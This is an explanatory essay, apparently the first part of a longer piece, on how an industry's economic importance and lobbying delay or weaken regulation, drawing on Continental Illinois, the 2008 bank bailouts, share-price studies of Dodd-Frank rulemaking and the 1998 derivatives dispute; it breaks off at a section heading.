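# How economic importance delays and weakens regulation: banking, energy, telecommunications and frontier AI

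## What makes an industry hard to regulate when the economy depends on it

Governments regulate most large industries by deciding who may enter, what risks firms may take and what happens to firms that break the rules. Some industries are also *economically systemic*, meaning that their failure or interruption would seriously harm the wider economy. Banks, energy suppliers and telephone networks are the usual examples, and people now argue about whether to include frontier AI firms, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such industries are hard to regulate because a strict rule can itself harm the economy. For example, officials and banks both know that a bank that has to become safer may lend less for a while.

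Economic importance is also a common reason for regulating an industry more strictly than others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put systemically important financial firms under heightened supervision and required large banks to write "living wills", plans for winding themselves up if they fail (Federal Reserve History, *Continental Illinois*). Switzerland, whose banks are very large for its economy, adopted capital rules stricter than the international minimum. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper 2017) points out that older scholarship, which stressed how far governments depend on the owners of capital, struggled to reconcile that dependence with how often business loses. An industry's economic importance alone is not enough to predict how strict its rules will be, so each outcome needs its own explanation.

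### Five kinds of dependence

"The economy depends on this industry" can mean several things, and officials fear something different under each.

The simplest form of dependence is on an industry's output and jobs. Governments fear layoffs because voters may blame them. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* puts the initial workforce of Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg at 12,000, in a state where about 1.1 million people work. State ministers openly courted Elon Musk, but environmental tests and residents' objections still delayed the plant. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, and the plant opened in March 2022.

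An industry is also harder to regulate when household savings are invested in it. Pension funds and ordinary savers own shares and bonds, so a rule that lowers the industry's expected profits can reduce their wealth on the day a minister announces it, before any firm has changed what it does. The minister fears being blamed for a slump. *Market exposure* is the extent to which savings, credit and public finances suffer when an industry's shares or debts lose value.

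The worry with credit is that borrowers who did nothing wrong will suffer, such as a sound business that can't meet its payroll because its bank has stopped lending. With an essential service such as electricity, telephone calls or payments, the worry is simply that the service will stop and nobody else will be able to supply it the same day. That risk depends heavily on how easily the supplier can be replaced, so a country that can't do without electricity may still depend very little on any one company that sells it. Omarova (2019) notes in *The "Too Big to Fail" Problem* that a financial firm's systemic importance depends on its size, its complexity, its links to other firms and how easily others could replace its services.

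National security claims are the hardest for an outsider to check. Officials cite a fear of relying on a foreign supplier in wartime or falling behind a rival, which is sometimes real and sometimes just convenient. In his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler gave the example of US quotas on imported oil, which were justified as national defence and raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. He pointed out that a tariff would have served that goal more cheaply because the Treasury would have kept the proceeds. His explanation for the quotas was that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

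These harms appear at different speeds, which affects how well anyone can test a warning about them. A blackout is visible in minutes and a bank run in days. But no one can observe a factory that a company would have built under looser rules, so a threat about future investment is easy to make and very hard to refute.

### Structural power

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, gave the classic account of why governments hesitate to regulate business in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and "The Market as Prison" (1982). Customers can refuse a product but, as Blokland summarises the argument, managers still choose where to build, which technology to use, how to organise the work and how much to invest. Those choices largely determine how many people have jobs and how fast the economy grows, which no national government can ignore. In a market economy, a government can forbid a factory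 to pollute but can't order anyone to build one, so it has to offer inducements and be careful about removing existing ones.

Many reforms would therefore lead firms to invest less or leave, and the resulting economic harm discourages governments from adopting them. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like it, but no party in power would do it if the result were mass unemployment and capital flight. Firms don't have to conspire or even lobby to prevent such a reform. Each makes its own investment decision, and officials who can foresee the combined effect drop the idea early. This is *structural power*, the influence a firm has because officials fear the economic harm if it invests less, leaves or fails. Good Authority, a political science site, concludes that no limit on political donations could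 remove this power.

Stated that simply, Lindblom's argument seems to leave no room for business ever to lose. David Vogel and other pluralists, who see policy as a contest among many groups, made roughly this criticism. *The Structural Power of Business* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) recounts how later writers kept his structural argument but added the people involved and their ideas about how an economy works. The addition seems right, because officials hesitate over a rule based on what they expect it to do. A minister who expects a bank to cope with a tougher rule has little reason to hold back because of the bank's size.

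A firm that can easily move abroad has more structural power than one with most of its customers at home. Research reported by Good Authority uses this difference to explain why the US government got better terms than the British government when both rescued their banks in 2008. Firms also depend on states. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) stresses that large firms need access to markets that states regulate. A bank that earns most of its money in America puts that income at risk if it antagonizes the American authorities.

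Firms can warn, openly or by implication, that a rule will make them invest less, lend less or move away. This is called a *disinvestment threat*. Before a Swedish election, for example, the industrialist Jacob Wallenberg warned of "entrepreneurs leaving the country". In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) studied policymaking under President Obama and concluded that other scholars had overstated the importance of donations and lobbying. Companies sometimes held back investment while demanding policy changes, which the three call a capital strike. At other times a hint of falling business confidence was enough to influence policy.

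### Lobbying and capture

*Instrumental power* is influence that a firm gains by doing something: lobbying, donating, supplying expertise or hiring former officials. A threat to disinvest is a borderline case, because making the threat is lobbying but its force comes from the economic harm that disinvestment would cause. Firms often have both kinds of power. Fairfield, who studied Chile's 2014 tax reform, argues that either kind can be enough for business to get its way, and that business influence is wider and more consistent where both are strong. Elections and popular mobilisation can counteract both kinds, so the fate of a rule depends heavily on *salience*, the amount of attention the public pays to an issue.

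*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The idea is associated with Stigler, although his 1971 article never uses the phrase. In Stigler's account, firms seek out rules that benefit them, whereas Lindblom's firms benefit because governments are afraid to write rules. An industry can ask the state to use its coercive power to provide money, keep out new competitors, restrict rival products or fix prices. Keeping out competitors usually benefits the industry most. Stigler observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938. Voters tolerate this because the effort of learning about airline licences would outweigh anything each of them could save, while the airlines have a strong reason to follow the issue closely.

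Stigler overstated his case when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point to the environmental and consumer laws that Congress passed over industry's objections, and to the deregulation of airlines, trucking and natural gas only a few years after he wrote. They also question his finding that states with longer rail hauls, where trucks competed less with railways, allowed heavier trucks. He attributed this to the railways' influence, but states with long hauls may simply be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

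According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds that even rules with real safety benefits can favour incumbents. His examples include Dodd-Frank, whose high administrative costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

Capture and structural power call for different remedies. Stigler thought that getting a different regulator meant changing its political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for their services to the industry. Those changes might end capture, but they wouldn't help an honest official who wants to act against a bank and fears the economic consequences.

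### Bank capital and Continental Illinois

Much of the evidence on all this comes from banking, where the central rule concerns capital. Here is a small bank's balance sheet:

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 90 | Deposits | 75 |
| Cash and bonds | 10 | Other borrowing | 21 |
| | | Shareholders' money (capital) | 4 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

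If borrowers default on 3 of the loans, the bank owns 97 and still owes 96, so its capital has shrunk from 4 to 1. If they default on 2 more, it owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Capital is the part of the bank's funding that it never has to pay back, so it can absorb losses. It is not a pile of cash in a vault. Regulators call the most reliable layer, the shareholders' money that takes losses first, *core capital*, or CET1. A capital rule sets a minimum for it, usually as a share of the bank's assets adjusted for risk. With 10 of capital instead of 4, the bank in the table could survive losses two and a half times as large. Bankers tend to resist such increases because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. The figure of 4 is realistic for its time. *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures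 American bank deposits, reports that capital at the ten largest US banks averaged from 3.5 to 4.6 percent of assets between 1977 and 1981.

One of those ten was Continental Illinois of Chicago, at 3.78 percent. In the mid-1970s it set out to become one of the country's biggest business lenders, and by 1981 it was the biggest, partly through oil and gas loans. It bought about $1 billion of these from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982, and many of Penn Square's loans turned out to be nearly worthless. Illinois law kept banks from opening branches, so Continental had few ordinary savers. It relied on large, short-term deposits and foreign borrowing, and insured deposits made up only about 15 percent of its liabilities.

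Supervisors had seen some of the trouble coming. A Federal Reserve governor later explained that nobody would have accepted an attempt to restrain the bank while it was growing and profitable. After Penn Square failed, Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, advised the directors to change the management and the lending policy. They refused. William Isaac, then head of the FDIC, recalled that they answered, "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame". He added that a regulator needs real nerve to accept that responsibility for one of the world's biggest banks. The regulators took no formal action that year. Acting may have made little difference by then, since the bad loans were already on the books, but Isaac's account shows clearly how structural power affects the regulators who face it.

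The run began around May 7, 1984, and in ten days Continental lost about 30 percent of its funding. On May 17 the authorities announced $2 billion of aid, a quarter of it from other banks, and the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, although its insurance limit was $100,000. When no buyer appeared, the FDIC agreed in July to take 80 percent of the holding company and replaced the top managers. The shareholders lost their investment, and the rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion. It also ended the agency's trial of a scheme under which large depositors would bear part of the loss when a bank failed. The agency had hoped to extend the scheme to banks of every size.

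Officials had feared "a national, if not an international crisis", as quoted by the R Street Institute. At least 180 other banks had substantial sums at stake in Continental. It is less clear whether the panic would have spread. According to Federal Reserve History, later studies of other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected it to.

At congressional hearings that autumn, C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency and supervisor of national banks, admitted that the government had no way to manage the failure of the very largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied: "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail". Commentators had already used the phrase in 1975 about the rescue of the aircraft maker Lockheed, as Omarova points out, but this exchange made it common. It refers to the belief that a government will rescue a firm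 because its collapse would cost more than the rescue. The FDIC considers "too big to liquidate" more accurate, since Continental's owners and managers lost nearly everything while its creditors were fully protected. A House study, reported by the Associated Press (1985), found that investors would prefer a "fail-safe" bank, which would put smaller banks at a disadvantage. The episode showed regulators backing away from a bank, but it also led Congress to tighten the conditions for rescuing uninsured creditors in 1991.

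### What can happen to a rule

Suppose that after a winter of blackouts, a legislature passes a law requiring every power company with more than 100,000 customers to hold ten days of reserve fuel by January 2030. Companies must pay a fine for each day they fall short.

In 2029 the companies report that their storage tanks won't be ready, so the regulator moves the date to January 2032 but still requires ten days of fuel. This is *delay*, which means starting, completing, applying or enforcing a rule later than planned. Next the legislature, worried about household bills, raises the threshold to a million customers and cuts the fuel requirement from ten days to six. This is *weakening*, because the rule now covers fewer firms and demands less of them. In January 2032 the largest company has only four days of fuel. The regulator could fine it but decides not to, fearing that the money would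 come out of the budget for tanks. This is *forbearance*, a regulator's decision not to apply a rule to a firm that breaks it. Forbearance is the hardest of the three to spot because the law hasn't changed. If the regulator stops fining anyone, forbearance also becomes a form of weakening.

Any of these decisions might be sensible. If nobody can build the tanks by 2030, insisting on the date achieves nothing.

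Economic pressure can reach a rule at six stages of its life, and it works differently at each:

1. The government decides whether to regulate at all, and which firms to cover. A company with 99,000 customers never has to ask for an exemption.
2. It sets the strictness: ten days of fuel, or six.
3. It sets deadlines. Postponing one is the easiest concession to make, because everyone involved can go on supporting the rule.
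4. Inspectors supervise. They measure the tanks, ask for corrections and judge how hard to push a company that is nearly compliant, much as Volcker had to with Continental's directors.
5. The regulator enforces the rule against a company that has broken it. The heaviest penalty on paper, closing the company, would cause the very blackout that the law exists to prevent.
6. Supporters defend the rule against repeal. By then there may have been ten mild winters in a row, and the tanks still cost money every year.

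## How to tell whether economic weight, lobbying or sound judgement changed a rule

In the fuel example, the legislature cut the reserve from ten days to six and gave household bills as its reason. An outsider can't tell much from that. The legislators may have feared what the power companies would do under a strict rule, or the companies' lobbyists may have drafted the amendment. Perhaps ten days was too many, or people had forgotten the blackouts and nobody objected. The explanation affects what to do next, because if ten days was a mistake, the new rule should stay.

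### Four explanations of a softened rule

Scholars who follow Lindblom would ask what the legislators feared. If structural power explains the change, relief should go to the firms whose cuts in lending, investment or output would hurt the economy most, including firms that never asked for it. It should come when the economy is weak or a large investment decision is pending, and officials should justify it by citing growth, credit and jobs. Some of this relief will leave no trace, because nobody outside the ministry saw the strict version of the rule.

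Scholars who stress instrumental power look at what firms did to influence a rule. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, explain that officials may treat banks leniently because they hope to work for one later, or in exchange for information that only banks hold. On this view, relief should go to firms that had access to officials, not to similar firms that didn't, and it should come soon after the meetings. The stated grounds will often be technical, and the new wording may resemble a passage in a company's letter.

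An official who softened the rule would probably defend the change as sound judgement, since the people who draft a rule can't know every cost. American law requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider the public's comments for this reason. If the official softened the rule because it cost too much, every firm with the same problem should get relief, whether or not it hired a lobbyist. The change should also come after new evidence, and an outsider should be able to check the figures. A rule can also change because the people in charge have changed their minds. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compares American rules for banks and for asset managers between 2008 and 2018, and traces their strictness partly to what regulators thought financial regulation was for.

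The last explanation is fading public attention. In his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper argued that business gets its way most easily on issues that voters ignore. The main clue is timing. Strict rules arrive just after a scandal and are relaxed some years later, although nobody has learned anything new about the costs. Officials describe the change as simplification or a cut in paperwork. Fading attention explains when a rule softens better than it explains who benefits. Somebody still has to ask for the change, so this explanation usually has to be combined with one of the others.

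People disagree about whether lobbying or economic weight mattered more when Congress relaxed parts of Dodd-Frank in 2018. Fortune (2023) described a campaign by hundreds of lobbyists, while Roberts (2025), in *Local Dependence*, puts more emphasis on the threat that smaller banks would lend less in particular districts.

Structural power and sound judgement are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose an official relaxes a capital rule because she expects the rule to reduce lending. She is responding to the banks' economic importance, and if her forecast is right, she is also making a sensible decision. Her motive is the same whether or not the forecast is right, but an outsider can check whether she had evidence for it and whether it came true.

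### Which banks could refuse a rescue in 2008

A firm's threat to harm the economy only has force if the firm could bear the consequences of carrying it out. The 2008 bank rescues show this unusually clearly because governments and banks had to settle their differences within a few days.

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, the American and British governments decided to put public money into their large banks in return for shares. Banks dislike such deals because the government becomes a part-owner and may interfere, existing shareholders' stake loses value, and people assume the bank is in trouble. Weak banks had no choice, but both governments also wanted healthy banks to take part, so that accepting the money would not mark a bank as weak. Healthy banks' payments could also help cover the cost of rescuing the others.

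The US government got Wells Fargo and JP Morgan to accept bailout money they didn't want, but the British government couldn't get HSBC to do the same. In *Structural power and bank bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke (2014) use interviews with senior officials and the banks' own accounts to explain the difference. They focus on these three healthy banks, which lost between 7 and 14 percent of their stock-market value between the start of 2007 and October 2008, while the average large bank in each country lost nearly half. Financial strength therefore can't explain why only HSBC managed to refuse.

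The two researchers explained this by where the banks earned their income. HSBC earned only about a fifth of its profits in Britain and made more in Hong Kong. It told the government that it didn't need or want the capital and would go to court if anyone tried to force it to take it. A government adviser told the researchers, "We couldn't force HSBC". HSBC sent the head of its British business to meet the Chancellor, when other banks might have sent their chief executive.

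The American meeting went very differently. On October 13, Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson brought together the heads of nine major banks at a day's notice. His talking points included a warning that regulators would require reluctant banks to take the capital "in any circumstance". When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned that they would call the next day to declare the bank short of capital, and that it would then be unable to raise money privately. All nine banks accepted. Wells Fargo did practically all its business in America, and JP Morgan did about three quarters of its business there.

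Culpepper and Reinke say that HSBC had what game theorists call an *outside option*, meaning an acceptable result if it turned the deal down. HSBC had enough income outside Britain to live with whatever British regulators might do to it later, so it didn't have to threaten to leave. American banks could also go to court and were legally free to move, but they had too little income elsewhere to fall back on, so in those talks it was the government that could make a credible threat.

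France and Germany fit the same pattern:

| Country | Healthy bank that resisted | Share of its income from home | Did all large banks take part? | Estimated result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo | about 100% | Yes | gain of $8–10 billion |
| France | Crédit Mutuel | 94% | Yes | gain of $1 billion |
| Britain | HSBC | 22% | No | loss of $14 billion |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank | 27% | No | loss of $55 billion |

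Lobbying doesn't explain these results well. American banks had the most frequent access to their finance ministry, and Paulson used to run Goldman Sachs, yet they got less of what they wanted than HSBC did. Concentration doesn't explain the results either. Culpepper and Reinke considered whether a few large banks find it easier to resist together, but France's banking sector was as concentrated as Britain's. Price is a more serious alternative explanation, since Britain asked for a 12 percent dividend on its capital and the United States for only 5 percent. But the American deal included warrants, rights to buy more shares later at the September 2008 price, which made the total cost to a healthy bank similar. And Barclays, a weaker British bank, turned down the state's money and then paid even more for capital from Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

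The comparison of who took part is more convincing than the comparison of gains and losses. The American government made a little over $4 billion from warrants in the nine banks, including about $3 billion from three that hadn't needed help. That is a small part of the gap between the American gain and the British loss. The British government also put its money into two very weak banks, and it would probably have lost heavily on them even if HSBC had joined.

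British officials drew up a plan that included HSBC and did not discover that they couldn't impose it until the bank refused. Officials don't always know how much power a firm has, so they can also overestimate it and give way to a threat that the firm would never have carried out. Records of a negotiation can show whether officials underestimated or overestimated the firm's power.

But a few days of crisis bargaining can't show how much lobbying matters in ordinary times. Most rules take shape over months, in meetings and letters about definitions that few voters will read. Culpepper and Reinke themselves warn against assuming that the same kinds of power matter in a crisis and in ordinary times.

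### What share prices reveal about lobbying

Dodd-Frank left hundreds of such decisions to regulators. An agency drafts a rule, publishes it as a proposal, invites written comments from anyone and then issues a final version. Companies can also meet the agency's staff while it is drafting the rule. It is hard to tell what companies gain from these meetings and comments, because a rule can run to hundreds of pages and affect every firm differently.

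If a new rule is more favourable to a company than investors expected, the company's shares should rise soon after the news comes out. The political scientist Brian Libgober applied this idea to the Federal Reserve's rulemaking under Dodd-Frank in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (2020). He found the exact minute of publication for 52 proposed rules and 37 final rules that came out while markets were open. The Fed had promised to log its meetings with outsiders, so he could also tell which listed companies had met its staff and when.

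Some shares jump about more than others, so he divided each price change by the amount that share would normally move in the same time:

standardised return = (price after *t* minutes − price at publication) ÷ (*σ* × √*t*)

Here *σ* is the typical size of the share's movement in one minute. The formula uses a square root because random ups and downs partly cancel out, so the typical movement over an hour is much less than sixty times that over a minute. If a share usually moves 2 cents in a minute, it usually moves about 15 cents in an hour, and a rise of 8 cents in an hour scores roughly 0.5.

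Libgober then compared companies that had lobbied on a rule with competitors that hadn't. In his closest matches, the companies had similar stock-market values, political spending and numbers of lawyers in senior positions.

Companies that had met the Fed's staff during drafting scored about 0.5 after the proposal came out. Their combined gain was worth more than $4 billion after half an hour and more than $10 billion after three hours. Their closest competitors also gained, scoring between a quarter and a third, and the companies' advantage over them was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion. Written comments seemed to have less effect. When a final rule appeared, companies that had commented did almost exactly as well as their closest competitors and somewhat better than competitors in general.

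As a check, Libgober read the first three requests in each of 215 comment letters from listed companies. About three quarters of the letters won at least a partial concession, but only 11 got all three requests in full. Over the next hour, shares tended to rise for companies that won something and fall for those that won nothing. He repeated the calculation for randomly chosen times and found no comparable gains.

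He thinks meetings work better because they come early and reach the right people. His main example is the Fed's rule on debit cards. Dodd-Frank required the Fed to ensure that the fees banks collect on debit card payments were reasonable, which could have meant many things, and the staff chose a fixed cap. The senior official in charge and two colleagues attended more than half of the drafting meetings with outsiders, while Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, attended one. By the time the proposal reached the Fed's governors, the staff had built the whole rule around the cap. Several governors were uneasy about setting prices at all, but the cap survived.

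In an earlier study of comments, *Lobbying with Lawyers* (2018), Libgober and Daniel Carpenter of Harvard began with 1,013 listed finance companies and used 50 proposed and 34 final rules. They ranked each company's share price movement in the hour after an announcement against its movements at the same time of day on the previous 200 trading days, so the 50th percentile meant an ordinary hour. In September 2016, for example, the Fed proposed limits on the physical commodities that banks could own. Goldman Sachs, which was heavily involved in commodities, lost over $1 billion in market value within five minutes, near the bottom of its usual range. Shares in the insurer MetLife, which the rule didn't cover, moved about as usual.

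After final rules, American financial firms that had commented ranked between 5 and 12 percentile points higher than firms that hadn't. Libgober and Carpenter calculate that this advantage was worth between $3.2 billion and $7.8 billion in total. They also note that the comments themselves may have changed nothing, because the same companies might have shaped the rule in earlier meetings. Libgober's later study makes that explanation more likely. When he compared companies with their closest competitors, the advantage from commenting disappeared, while the advantage from meetings remained.

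Researchers looked closely at the Volcker Rule, which stops banks from speculating with their own money but lets them hold securities in order to trade with customers. The two activities are hard to tell apart, so the draft included an appendix of tests for distinguishing them. Morgan Stanley asked regulators to delete the appendix, and the final rule left it out. In the next hour, firms whose letters the regulators had cited on this point reached about the 64th percentile. But only thirty firms commented, so the cited firms' lead over the others could easily have been chance.

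### Why a price rise doesn't prove undue influence

Share prices respond to the difference between what investors expected and what they got. If investors had feared something worse, shares will rise across the industry, and the gains of companies that never met the Fed suggest that this happened to some extent. Companies that lobby may also differ from their competitors in ways that matching can't remove. Perhaps they had more to lose or were better prepared to adapt. Libgober accepts that his results don't establish cause and effect, and notes that companies that lobby sometimes do worse than their competitors.

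Comparing companies that lobbied with companies that did not can also make lobbying look less effective than it was. If one payment company persuades the Fed to exempt its type of business, a competitor with the same type of business benefits even if it did not lobby.

Proof that a meeting changed a rule would not show whether the change was bad. Suppose a draft accidentally bans a harmless practice and a bank points this out. Correcting the mistake improves the rule and raises the bank's share price. Investors are reacting to the bank's expected profits, so their reaction doesn't show what the public gained or lost.

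The debit card cap shows how difficult it can be to tell why a rule changed. The Fed first proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment. It then received some 11,000 comments, Congress held hearings, and a bill to repeal the provision came close to passing the Senate. The final cap was about 21 cents. Both figures came from the same survey of 131 banks, which the Fed had carried out before it proposed anything, so new survey data can't explain the change. Half of the banks had costs of 12 cents or less, and four fifths had costs of 21 cents or less. The Fed had decided to protect more of the high-cost banks. It could reasonably say that a cap below the costs of half the banks was too harsh, but the record is also consistent with a retreat under pressure.

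### Bank lobbying before and after the crisis

Studies of single rules can't show whether lobbying changes policy in general. Igan and Lambert reviewed the wider evidence on American banks, drawing mainly on four studies that one or both of them had worked on. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with regulatory capture and that banks' political influence before 2008 helped cause the financial crisis.

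One of those studies, by Igan and Mishra, covers 47 financial bills that Congress considered between 1999 and 2006. None of the bills that would have tightened regulation became law, while 16 percent of those that would have loosened it did. That difference could reflect the mood of the time, so Igan and Mishra looked at legislators who changed their position when a similar proposal came back in a new form. A typical increase in lobbying spending (one standard deviation) went with a rise of 3.7 percentage points in the chance that a legislator would switch towards deregulation. The chance rose by 2.5 points when one of the legislator's former staff lobbied on the bill.

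These effects are modest, and Igan and Lambert say they don't prove that lobbying caused the switches. Lobbyists may have given legislators good information, or the two sides may have reached an honest compromise. Igan and Lambert lean towards capture partly because other research on American lobbyists found that personal contacts matter more to their work than expertise. They recommend more openness about how regulators reach decisions and stronger checks on those decisions, but they don't want to ban lobbying.

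Their spending figures are also evidence against the simple view that money buys weak rules. Banks spent $36 million on lobbying in 1999 and $88 million in 2014, yet Congress passed Dodd-Frank in between. Strict rules give banks more to lobby about, so high spending can be a sign that an industry is losing. The amounts are also small for such large companies. Citigroup spent about $5.5 million on lobbying in 2016, when its fourth-quarter revenue alone was $17 billion.

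Expertise may matter more than donations when regulators write the rules under a new law. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected more than 260,000 comments on Dodd-Frank rules for *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*. They found that agencies were more likely to repeat the language of wealthier organisations in the explanations that accompany final rules. Better legal and technical arguments accounted for much of that advantage, while campaign donations accounted for little. But an agency can discuss a bank's argument at length and still reject it, so repeated language is better evidence that the agency considered an argument than that it changed the rule in response.

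Ziegler and Woolley (2016) were more hopeful, finding that new advocacy groups had limited the banks' influence after 2010. Carpenter and colleagues cite them alongside Gordon and Rosenthal, who found that a broad coalition had countered the largest firms over a rule requiring lenders to keep part of the risk on loans they sell. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013) quotes a journalist who praised AFR, Better Markets and Public Citizen for their work on the rules. Press coverage chosen by a campaign group is weak evidence of its success, but it does show that others besides the banks were working on the details.

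Congress also created a new consumer finance regulator in 2010, even though observers would normally have expected its supporters to lose, as Kastner points out in *Tracing policy influence of diffuse interests*. Her work on Europe, *From outsiders to insiders* (2017), found that newly active groups got their main demands into EU policy in some cases and failed in others. They succeeded by offering their own expertise and working closely with policymakers.

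These findings are compatible with the share-price studies. Libgober asked whether companies that lobbied did better than companies that didn't, while Ziegler and Woolley asked whether organised opponents reduced banks' influence. The answer to both can be yes. Advocacy groups probably help least on technical rules, since other research that Carpenter and colleagues cite finds that groups outside the industry rarely take part in those.

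### Checking a case

The most useful evidence often comes from cases where the strict rule took effect, such as in a neighbouring country, at firms just above a size threshold, or in the months before the government granted relief. In the fuel example, suppose a neighbouring state kept its ten-day reserve and household bills there hardly rose. The legislature's forecast would then look wrong, even if the legislators had believed it.

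Culpepper and Reinke report that large banks regularly threatened to leave when the United States, the European Union and Switzerland introduced rules on executives' pay. Lawmakers went ahead anyway, and no exodus had occurred by the time the two researchers wrote. That was a reason to doubt the next such warning. It didn't prove that the rules were harmless, because a bank can stay and still hire fewer people, and some effects take years.

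If the harm did appear, the government may have been right to soften the rule even though lobbyists had asked for it. So it helps to judge the decision separately from the pressure behind it. More than one column of this table will often fit a case:

| What to check | Economic weight | Lobbying | Sound judgement | Fading attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who got relief? | Firms the economy would miss, even silent ones | Firms that met officials, more than similar firms that didn't | Every firm with the same costs | Whichever firms were still asking |
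| When? | In a slump, or before a big investment decision | Soon after private meetings, often before a public draft | After new evidence about costs | Years after the scandal, without new evidence |
| On what stated grounds? | Growth, credit or jobs | Technical points that match a firm's requests | Figures that outsiders can check | Simplification or less paperwork |
| Could the firm afford to carry out its threat? | Yes, or officials believed so | Makes little difference | Makes little difference | Makes little difference |
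| Did the predicted harm appear where the rule took effect? | Sometimes; fear was enough | Often less than firms claimed | Yes, roughly as forecast | Usually nobody checked |

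## Deciding to regulate and choosing which firms are covered

An agency usually begins a new rule by asking questions. In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures exchanges, published a list of questions about derivatives. It had not yet proposed a rule, but critics complained that merely asking might disturb the market, and by October Congress had forbidden the agency to act on the answers.

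### The derivatives dispute of 1998

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In a simple swap, a company with a floating-rate loan pays a bank a fixed amount each month, and the bank pays the company an amount that follows the floating rate, which protects the company if rates rise. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, but the 1998 dispute was about those that two parties agree privately, or "over the counter".

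The legal status of swaps was uncertain, as Jickling explains in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (2003). In 1974 Congress had given the CFTC exclusive authority over futures, which set a price now for a later sale, and over similar contracts. Nearly all of these contracts had to trade on regulated exchanges. Swaps closely resembled futures, but the CFTC did not regulate them when banks began selling them in the 1980s, and in 1993 it exempted many of them. Traders still worried that a court might rule that swaps were illegal futures, which could have voided contracts worth trillions of dollars.

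Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, thought the market had outgrown the 1993 exemptions. She raised the subject with other financial regulators in April 1998. Handwritten notes of that meeting appear in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin told her that the financial community was "petrified", and that the Treasury would publicly deny the CFTC's authority if she went ahead. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, worried that the market could move to London. Arthur Levitt, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought it would be "problematic" for her to go public without the other agencies' support.

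She published the questions on May 7, and they were mild. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) invited comments on topics including registration, capital, record-keeping and sales practices. The agency said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might ease its restrictions as well as add to them. Existing exemptions stayed in force, and any new restriction would apply only to future contracts. The agency cited the market's growth as a reason for the review. Interest rate and currency contracts outstanding in mid-1997 had a notional value of about $28.7 trillion, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Notional value is the sum used to calculate the parties' payments, and it greatly overstates what they could lose. The agency put the contracts' market value at about 3 percent of it, or $860 billion.

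Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt replied the same day with a joint statement saying they had "grave concerns" and doubted that the CFTC had authority over the market (Treasury Department, 1998). In June they sent Congress a bill to stop the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps while a committee of regulators studied the subject for up to a year.

Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, gave the fullest public defence of the bill that July in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. He told senators that the questions had "cast the shadow of regulatory uncertainty over an otherwise thriving market". Reportedly, dealers were pulling back from selling farm businesses protection against price swings, companies were delaying deals, and a software firm had chosen Britain over the United States. He warned that a small change in regulation could make a country permanently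 lose its lead in a fast-moving industry.

Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, had pointed out the weakness in this argument in her comments on testimony prepared by the Treasury. "By this argument, we could never discuss possible regulation of any market," she wrote. Summers did explain to the senators why he thought this case was different. The CFTC had reviewed plenty of its rules without upsetting anyone, he said, but it had no legal power to exempt futures on most securities from the requirement to trade on an exchange. If it claimed that swaps were futures, then privately agreed swaps on shares or corporate debt might become illegal, and whoever was losing money on one could refuse to pay.

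That was a real problem, but it justified only part of the bill. Congress could have protected existing contracts, as the bill did to a limited extent, without stopping the CFTC from proposing rules.

Born agreed in July to propose nothing until Congress reconvened the following year. In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had used derivatives to make very large bets with borrowed money, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. Congress still imposed a six-month moratorium on the CFTC in October. Born left the agency the next June.

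*Turning a Blind Eye* (Wilmarth, 2013) attributes the lenient financial regulation of this period to lobbying and donations, competition among regulators to supervise large institutions, the prospect of jobs in the industry, and a shared belief in Washington that strict rules would send business abroad. Rubin's career fits that account, since he came to the Treasury from Goldman Sachs and later joined Citigroup. Still, the fear of losing the market was probably sincere, since Greenspan raised it in private as well as in public. But the evidence Summers cited for it was "discussions with market participants". Structural power and lobbying are very hard to separate here because officials relied on the market's own dealers to tell them how likely it was to leave.

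### The 2000 Act and the Enron loophole

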